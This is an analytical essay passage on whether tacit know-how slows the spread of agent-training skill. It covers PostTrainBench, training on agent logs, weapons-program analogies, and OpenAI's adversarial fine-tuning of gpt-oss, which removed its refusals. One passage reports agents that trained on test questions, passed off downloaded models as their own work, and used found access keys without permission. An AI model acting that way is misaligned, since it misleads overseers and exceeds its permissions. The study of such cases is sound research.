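Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents a language model that had only learned to predict text, a test on which to improve the model's score, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. The agents received no code, data or settings to start from. The study used four small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, tool use, writing and health advice. The models had a weighted average score of 7.5 percent before the agents trained them. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2 percent.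 The versions that the models' own developers had trained scored 51.1 percent.

In one published record of an agent's work, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a small Gemma model better at writing short programs. It found a public dataset, wrote a training program and started a run on about 203,000 examples. The run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38 percent complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a shorter run. The new model failed to load because a file was missing, so the agent identified the file and downloaded it. After one more round of training, the model's score had risen from zero to 37 percent. The agent's use of Claude cost less than $5, and the processor time at most about $30.

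An experienced engineer would probably have estimated how long the first run would take before starting it. But the agent recovered, and it fixed a fault that could have taken a beginner an afternoon to fix. Its final score was still well below the 71.5 percent that the developers' own versions of the four models averaged on the same test.

When Rank and colleagues showed the untrained models a few worked examples with each question, their average score rose to 18.1 percent. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore come from teaching a model to answer in the expected format. But the developers' versions are a demanding comparison, because expert teams built them with far more computing power. A fairer test would give a human engineer the same ten hours and the same processor.

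Agents did best on narrow targets. One trained a Gemma model to call software functions correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. The agent optimized its model for that one test, while Google wanted a good general assistant. A group with a harmful purpose might also be satisfied with a model that does one thing well, provided the group can reliably measure success.

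Scores have risen quickly. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9 percent, while one using Opus 4.6 averaged 23.2 percent a few months later. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives later results for one of the four starting models. The untrained model scored 4.5 percent, the version trained by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5 percent, and the developer's own version scored 44.8 percent. The agent therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version. In the original study, the best agent closed a little over a third of the gap, averaged across all four models. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that agents could soon close most of the gap on such tasks.

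However, these tasks are easier than the ones that caused most of the trouble described in earlier sections. The agent in the published record trained on worked examples and didn't use reinforcement learning. The models were small, and most of the tests required a single answer rather than dozens of actions in an environment. An agent can do well on these tasks without being able to explain why a large multi-turn run collapses after 1,600 steps. Ten hours is also too short for some of these failures to appear.

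### Learning the trade from logs

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that even the strongest models make recurring mistakes when they train other models. Some tried one recipe after another without looking at the cases their model got wrong, much as Kuaishou's engineers tuned the algorithm before reading their rollouts. Others trained repeatedly on tiny datasets and overlooked a setting that controls when a model stops writing.

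Gao and colleagues wrote extra instructions against these mistakes and had strong models work through 281 training tasks. They discarded sessions in which the models made these mistakes, cheated or failed to improve the target model. They trained smaller open-weight models on the 324 sessions they kept. The table shows how well each of these smaller models performed as an agent on PostTrainBench without the extra instructions.

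| Model running the agent | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before training | 13.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after training on the sessions | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 |

The trained Qwen model did about as well as GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. Sociologists would expect this skill to pass through apprenticeship, but the smaller model acquired it through distillation, by training on records of what competent agents had done, including how they diagnosed failures.

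Some features of the experiment helped the model. Gao and colleagues downloaded useful datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had chosen in published runs, so the model had less searching to do. They also ran GPT-5.5 at medium effort. It's unclear whether the model learned judgment that would carry over to unfamiliar problems or mainly a good routine for this kind of task. A good routine may still be enough for someone who has this kind of task.

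PaperBench asks models to replicate recent AI research from scratch, which is closer to the situation of an outsider working from a published method. OpenAI ran it in August 2025 and found that its new open-weight models did no better than its earlier o3 and o4-mini.

Agents still seem weaker at deciding what a result means. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. The study covered only two papers, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. If the pattern holds, this weakness would hinder copying less than discovery, since an imitator mostly needs engineering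 and can let others decide which ideas are worth pursuing.

The laboratories report more progress in their own work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February, with people supervising. In *Research acceleration*, also from September, OpenAI says that it has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The agents also work under some of the most experienced people in the field, and a newcomer with the same agent would not have that supervision.

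### What a closed group knows

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) doubt that language models can acquire the knowledge that matters most at a research frontier. In their account, new scientific knowledge begins in conversation within small groups of experts who trust each other. Only some of it reaches print, usually after the experts have begun to agree. Language models learn from text, so they miss the early conversations.

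Collins and Thorne illustrate this with gravitational-wave physicists. Collins sent several of them a paper by a physics professor that criticized the standard way of detecting the waves. It looked professional, but the physicists all decided to ignore it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and the style and line of argument seemed typical of cranks. Collins and Thorne think that people learn to make such judgments by growing up in the field. A model could count citations or look up an author's record, but they doubt that statistics would match the physicists' sense of what deserves attention.

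An agent that trains models needs similar judgment, because the literature is full of conflicting advice. For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues set up custom models to give priority to selected fringe physics papers and compared the models' answers with those of experts. They conclude that fringe material can easily influence the models. But they had told the models to favor those papers, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what a model would do if it found them by itself. An agent in machine learning can also test doubtful advice on a small model before relying on it, which is much harder with a theory of gravitational waves.

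Collins and Thorne accept that relational tacit knowledge does get written down. They return to the TEA laser, which British laboratories struggled to copy in the early 1970s. Builders who followed the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy component on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had seen a working laser mounted the component upside down above the electrode, which kept one wire short. The reason this mattered became widely understood and written down only later. But Collins and Thorne point out that researchers keep producing new tacit knowledge, so a model that learns from text would always be somewhat behind.

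How far AI systems lag behind matters when the question is about delay. Collins and Thorne discuss a simplified version of the Monty Hall puzzle, a well-known problem about choosing between doors. ChatGPT got this version wrong in 2023, but models were solving it about a year later. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to people writing about the puzzle or correcting the models by hand, not to better reasoning. Even if they are right, the delay was similar to the time that many of the named tricks in agent training stayed secret or unknown.

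Machine learning also leaves an unusually complete written record. When engineers fix a fault in an open framework, the code, the measurements and often the whole argument about the cause stay online. For example, the forum discussion in which prime-rl's developers suspected the wrong part of their software includes the ideas that turned out to be false. Collins would once have had to visit a laboratory to hear such a conversation. Gao and colleagues' result suggests that a model can learn a fair amount from a few hundred such records.

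Agents can also learn by trial and error, which Collins and Thorne's argument largely leaves out. An agent building a virtual equivalent of the laser could try the component in several places and keep the position that works, even if no one has written about where it should go. This works best when attempts are quick and the results are easy to check. If each attempt takes a week on hundreds of processors, the agent depends much more on what others already know.

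Much of the record remains private, however, including most failed runs, internal messages and code reviews. Outsiders' models can't learn from these, but a company can give its own agents access to them. Collins and Thorne observe that nobody invites language models into the places where experts talk. An AI company can easily do this, and most of its experts' conversation is already in writing. AI systems could then help newcomers with what is public while also helping the leading laboratories make better use of what they keep secret.

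### Learning the skill or doing without it

A novice who uses an agent, like one who runs a ready-made recipe, may get a trained model without learning how to train one. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned without help. They also mention experienced doctors who, after several months of routinely using AI, found fewer growths when they examined patients without it. Both findings concern legitimate work, but they suggest that AI help often replaces a skill without building it.

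This is fine for the novice until the agent makes a mistake it doesn't notice or reports a success that isn't real. Some agents in PostTrainBench trained on the test questions, and some downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own work. Others found access keys and used them without permission to generate data. Rank and colleagues caught such cases by having another language model review each run. A novice who looked only at the final score might believe the training had worked.

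Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about advice that a beginner can't evaluate therefore applies to machine learning too, but less strongly. A novice can try the new model on fresh tasks, where a model that merely memorized a test will soon fail, and can see that failure without understanding the training. As with verifiers, testing is much harder when success can be observed only in the physical world.

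An agent also has to be given a goal. In PostTrainBench, the researchers chose the starting model and the test, and the agent only had to raise the model's score. Someone who wants an agent for a new purpose still has to define success and make sure the verifier is sound, even if AI systems do some of that work.

### Limits on access

Companies can refuse dangerous requests or restrict their strongest models to approved customers. In biology, these limits may deny novices some help, although Brent and McKelvey argue that users can still get it by inventing a plausible legitimate purpose. In machine learning, companies have a harder time knowing what to refuse. A request to find out why a training run is unstable looks the same whether it comes from a student or from someone who wants a dangerous agent. The harmful purpose may appear only in the tasks chosen for training, which the user can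 leave out of the conversation.

Restrictions also help only as far as the restricted models are better than the ones anyone can download. In Rank and colleagues' tests, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot, scored 13.9 and 10.3 percent, about half the best closed model's score. In Gao and colleagues' later tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 slightly outscored GPT-5.5. *TrainExplorer* puts Kimi K3 at 30.3 percent, almost level with Claude Opus 4.8 at 30.8, though still behind GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI points out that a developer can't withdraw access to an open-weight model or add safeguards after releasing it. People can therefore already get much of the help they need with ordinary post-training from models that no company controls, but help with the largest and least stable runs may still depend on restricted models.

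## Does the comparison with weapons hold, and what can policy take from it?

Missing know-how slowed weapons programs partly because practice was scarce. Designers saw few test explosions, and a new program had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium before anyone could learn to work with it. If people who train agents can practice easily, we expect them to make up for missing know-how much sooner.

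### Materials, hands and secrecy

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that the two technologies are alike in one helpful way, since both need physical inputs that few actors control. The United States and China have more than two thirds of the world's supply of the computing power that advanced models require. But chips have many ordinary uses and, unlike plutonium, can be rented by anyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments could at least partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, though enforcement still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

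Control over materials also depends on control over know-how. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project, describes how the Western Allies tried to gain control of the world's high-quality uranium ore. Enriching uranium for the simplest kind of bomb was slow and expensive with the Soviet Union's poorer ore, but that ore was good enough for making plutonium. Spies had supplied the design of a plutonium bomb, which made the control on ore less effective. Limits on chips could likewise become less effective if someone publishes a training method that needs fewer of them.

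Agent training requires little physical skill and fewer specialties than weapons work. A bomb project needed metallurgists, chemists and explosives experts, while an agent project mainly needs software engineers, people who understand the training algorithms, and someone who knows the field the tasks come from. The basic skills are also common. Dennis points out that American physicists of the 1930s had often built radios as a hobby, so they already knew how to solder, read circuit diagrams and diagnose faults. Programming gives newcomers to AI a similar start, and far more people can program today than could build a radio then.

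Outsiders find it much harder to notice someone practicing AI training than someone practicing nuclear weapons work. Klyman and Piliero note that reactors, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to spot when they cross borders. A small training run on rented processors looks like any other customer's work. Very large runs are harder to hide because they need huge data centers. But Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, expects smaller models and decentralized training to weaken oversight that relies on tracking computing power.

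Secrecy is also less of a handicap for groups that train agents than it was for weapons programs, which suffered when their people couldn't talk to each other or to outsiders. A secretive group can download a framework and read other people's arguments about failed runs without telling anyone. If it gets stuck, it can often reproduce the fault on a harmless task and ask about that. It can also check copied training code by trying it on a small model the same day. By contrast, the leaders of the Soviet bomb project, who expected to be executed if the first test failed, took some reassurance from having received the plutonium design from two spies.

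### Slow lessons from long attempts

Practice gets more expensive as tasks get longer. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how little a model can learn from a long attempt that ends only in success or failure. The result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

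H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.29 bits when p is 0.05, and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. A model that almost always fails therefore learns little from each attempt, however long the attempt is.

Ord compares this with ordinary pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Each token provides at most about 16 bits of information at the start and perhaps 3 bits later, when the model can already guess most of what follows. An attempt of 10,000 tokens that yields one bit provides 0.0001 bits per token. For agent tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt might need a million tokens, which gives a millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than in late pre-training.

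These figures describe what the model can learn. An engineer who reads the attempt may learn much more from it, such as that the sandbox crashed at step 12. But reading doesn't help much with questions such as whether a new learning rate is slightly better than the old one. Suppose the change raises the success rate from 50 to 55 percent. To detect that difference with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), the engineer needs about 800 attempts under each setting. At $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize assumed, 1,600 attempts of 10,000 tokens cost $240, while 1,600 attempts of a million tokens cost $24,000. Testing thirty such changes with million-token attempts would cost $720,000, not counting the training.

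This is still very cheap compared with a nuclear test, and engineers can find many faults on short tasks first. Ord allows that partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt, and that his calculation gives only upper limits on what a model learns. A bit about whether the agent succeeded may also be worth more than a bit about the wording of a careless internet comment, so reinforcement learning isn't necessarily a million times less useful. Still, his comparison suggests that a group can learn to train agents on short tasks quite cheaply and then be unable to afford practice on long ones.

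Ord guesses that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills very well but improves other skills less than pre-training does. A group with one harmful purpose might not mind a narrow agent. But if its task is far from what developers normally train for, the group would get less help from their work and have to build more of its own training environments.

### A blueprint and a finished model

The two cases differ most in what happens after somebody succeeds. Pakistan reportedly still needed years to build a bomb from a tested Chinese design. Someone who downloads an open-weight agent doesn't have to repeat the training, because the parameters already contain the results of the engineers' judgment about rewards, settings and failing runs.

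Downloading a model is therefore more like receiving a finished bomb than a blueprint, except that people can copy and reuse the file without limit. A working code repository is in between, because its user still has to pay for the processors and build new tasks for any new purpose.

Using a model may still take some skill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and gave access only to a limited group of organizations. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that small open-weight models recovered much of the same analysis when he gave them the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. He concludes that the real advantage lies in the system that security experts build around a model. His company, AISLE, sells such a system, so he has an interest in that conclusion. If he is right, a group with a good model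 still needs a system around it, although other people can publish that software too.

### Three kinds of imitator

How much a group gains from published work depends on what it can already do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to apply a piece of research but not to discover it themselves. The zone differs for each part of a publication. A new insight mostly helps very capable groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less capable groups, since the strongest ones could write it from the paper. Trained parameters help groups that can't afford the training.

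The argument that missing know-how will delay dangerous agents therefore has to be about a particular group, and its premises hold better for some of the three groups in this table than for others.

| Group | Does it need know-how that documents don't carry? | Is that know-how hard to get another way? | Is the delay long enough to matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory | Yes, some | Mostly no | Sometimes; probably months |
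| Funded team without experience | Yes, a lot | Partly | Probably, but nobody has measured it |
| Small group adapting an open-weight model to one harmful task | Little to remove safeguards; more to add a new skill | Mostly no, if the model is already close to the task | Rarely, once a suitable model is public |

A rival laboratory already has people who can diagnose failing runs, and it can pay for its own experiments, but it may lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes this as one of the hardest things for a spy to steal. It cites an observation by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that professors at Berkeley have better taste than advanced doctoral students, who have better taste than beginners. But nobody knows whether taste differs by nearly as much between researchers at the best laboratory and those at the second-best.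 The short lags between leading developers suggest that, at least for copying, any such advantage is worth no more than months.

A long delay is most plausible for a team with money but no experience. It can hire people, rent processors and pay for failed runs, but it may not know whom or what to trust. Dennis makes a similar point about Libya's nuclear purchases, where an unscrupulous supplier could have sold slightly defective equipment to buyers who couldn't tell. A team that can't recognize bad training environments could easily spend a year's budget on them. However, such a team has little reason to train an agent from scratch if it can download one that is good enough.

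How hard it is for a small group to modify a strong open-weight model depends on what the group wants to change. Removing the model's refusals takes little skill, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of several models. Teaching the model to do something it couldn't do before is harder, because the group needs suitable tasks, a sound verifier and perhaps someone who knows the subject.

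### How OpenAI tested a capable attacker

OpenAI examined adaptation of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who understood machine learning, had strong reinforcement learning software, could collect specialized data and could spend millions of dollars on processors, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The risk assessment did not count on missing know-how to hold this attacker back. Wallace and colleagues then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training software.

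The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With only mild tuning of the settings, its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer specialized questions, some of them based on laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors. The trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, but lower on the three other internal tests. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for "High" risk.

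For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a system or decodes something to find a hidden piece of text. They gave it web access but blocked sites that contained solutions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. The trained model misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early.

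So even engineers with excellent tools and a large budget gained little in hacking. The main obstacle seems to have been this model's general ability as an agent, which it had already been trained extensively to improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other possible reasons, including a small training set with no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, so someone with better data might have achieved more. They also used fairly simple software around the model.

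Repeated attempts could partly make up for a lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them at least once. An attacker could make that many tries on a private copy of a program, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would be easy to notice.

The assumption of such a capable attacker was too pessimistic as a description of a typical misuser in 2025. Few small groups have anything like OpenAI's training software, and Wallace and colleagues note that some of their biology datasets took more expertise to build than a novice would have. But OpenAI had to decide whether to release parameters that it could never take back. A model may stay in use for years, while frameworks improve and AI agents get better at training other models. One skilled person could also do the difficult work and publish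 the result for everyone else. For an irreversible decision, it seems right to ask what the most capable likely user could do, as long as nobody reads the answer as a forecast of what most users will do.

Some features of the study make the risk look smaller. METR (2025), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the methods before the release. It notes that the assumed attacker doesn't include a better-funded company that retrains the model, perhaps for legitimate biology, and releases the new parameters. Other people could then build on that company's work without having its skills. Wallace and colleagues also examined how much gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models that people could already download. They warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little.

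METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considers five of its six most urgent ones implemented and the sixth partly addressed. It had asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High" risk. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore examine how capable the assumed attacker was, but not exactly how much danger OpenAI would have accepted. METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. OpenAI reports that its own Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the results.

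### What governments could do with a delay

The most direct use of a delay is to prepare for its end. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments can't keep a given ability scarce forever, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, but they can use the buffer to strengthen defenses. They could help power grids and hospitals improve their security against hacking, and prepare for biological threats with better disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends more work on adaptation, because limiting the spread of AI gets harder as more developers appear.

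But defenders may not be fast enough. According to SC Media UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expects many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that many systems stay unpatched for months or years, and Aspen Digital finds that the new models have made flaws faster to find but not to fix. A year of delay gives little protection to an operator who needs two years to install a fix. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, which is one of the fears about autonomous agents.

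If know-how passes through people, governments could also pay attention to who hires them. After the Cold War, the United States ran programs meant to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills, though Dennis notes that these programs seem to have missed the one who went to Iran. For AI, a government could watch for a small team of experienced engineers joining an unknown organization with no obvious product. But millions of people change jobs for ordinary reasons, and suspicion can drive away the people a country most wants to keep. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that security measures may make things worse if they push scientists out of careful projects. Documents can also carry a lot of information. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages from the bomb project, enough to describe machinery and whole factories in detail.

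Developers could also be more selective about what they publish. Failure records and training logs contain much of the know-how missing from recipes, and a ready-made environment for a hazardous task lets its user skip the hardest part of adapting a model. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their method and kept the parameters of their most dangerous versions private. This selectivity makes most sense for hazardous environments, which few legitimate users need. It makes less sense for general logs, because they help everyone who trains models, and a student with a failing run may need them as much as a criminal does.

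The American government faced a similar choice in August 1945, when it released the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, cared most about protecting the advanced technical secrets, so the report omitted many of them. His critics thought the general outline was already a great help. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who judges that the critics were "more right than wrong". Soviet engineers used the report as a primer and a checklist of problems to solve, and spies filled in some of the gaps. Similarly, a developer that withholds its logs but announces which approach worked may reveal more than it thinks.

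Hosted training services are another place for checks. They attract customers who can't run large models themselves, so these customers may include the people whom missing know-how would otherwise delay. Because the model runs on the service's processors, the operator could look for signs of hazardous work in the model's attempts. This would intrude on customers' privacy, and the signs may be hard to interpret because, as Klyman and Piliero point out, the same system can help to design medicines or poisons. A group can also avoid the checks by using its own machines. The largest models still need more hardware than most small groups own, so the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* goes too far when it argues that models on local hardware have already ended the detection of misuse through cloud services. But checks will catch fewer people as smaller models improve.

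Governments could also measure each year how much skill a fixed result requires. Without such measurements, they can only guess how quickly this part of the delay is shrinking. Most current estimates track computing power instead. Kembery cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13. After three years, the same result would need about a twentieth of the computation, or anywhere from a seventh to less than a hundredth. To measure skill, researchers could give teams with different amounts of experience the same budget and a harmless agent task, then record how long each team takes and what help it uses. Such trials would be expensive and, like the laboratory trial in biology, might have too few participants for a clear answer. The results might also not carry over to hazardous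 tasks.

### When publication helps defenders

Publishing less to prolong the delay always has drawbacks, and sometimes it makes people less safe. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing what attackers and defenders would each gain from a publication. Attackers gain most if they couldn't have found the knowledge themselves but can use it. Defenders gain most if they didn't know about the problem, if more people will now work on it, and if a good solution exists and can spread easily.

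Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a vendor can write a fix in weeks and send it to users automatically. Locks do not meet them. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system with one that has no master key. Nuclear research meets the conditions even less well, since knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

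Publishing some methods for training agents helps defenders more than publishing others. If someone publishes a trick that models use to cheat a common verifier, other developers can repair their own environments, much as they would patch a program. Shared training code also lets independent researchers study how agents learn to deceive a verifier, which they couldn't do with a finished model alone. The defensive case for publishing an environment that teaches an agent to attack water systems is much weaker, because utilities would mostly need to know about the weaknesses the agent exploits and would rarely need to train it.

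Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits human habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This applies more to a program that imitates voices than to a fix for rounding errors. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, which they say could outweigh the harm.

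People who favor openness often add that secrecy is pointless because someone else will publish soon anyway. When OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to make this point. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, since otherwise each can use the others as an excuse. They add that even if a hostile state could repeat the work, many weaker groups could not. The reply is fair, but such a rule only works if most of the field follows it, and today's leading open-weight developers work in several countries and compete with each other.

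Restrictions can also put defenders at a disadvantage. IAPS notes that the people who maintain open-source software, on which much of the economy depends, often lack money and may not have access to models like Mythos. Lawfare supports giving defenders early access but warns that this delays benefits for everyone else. Kembery adds that small models can run on a person's own device, which protects privacy, and that heavy regulation could concentrate power in a few companies and governments. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that secrecy could make AI systems more opaque and therefore riskier. For example, a laboratory that publishes nothing about its failed runs may slow its imitators by a few months, but outsiders will also find it harder to notice if its agents have learned to cheat.
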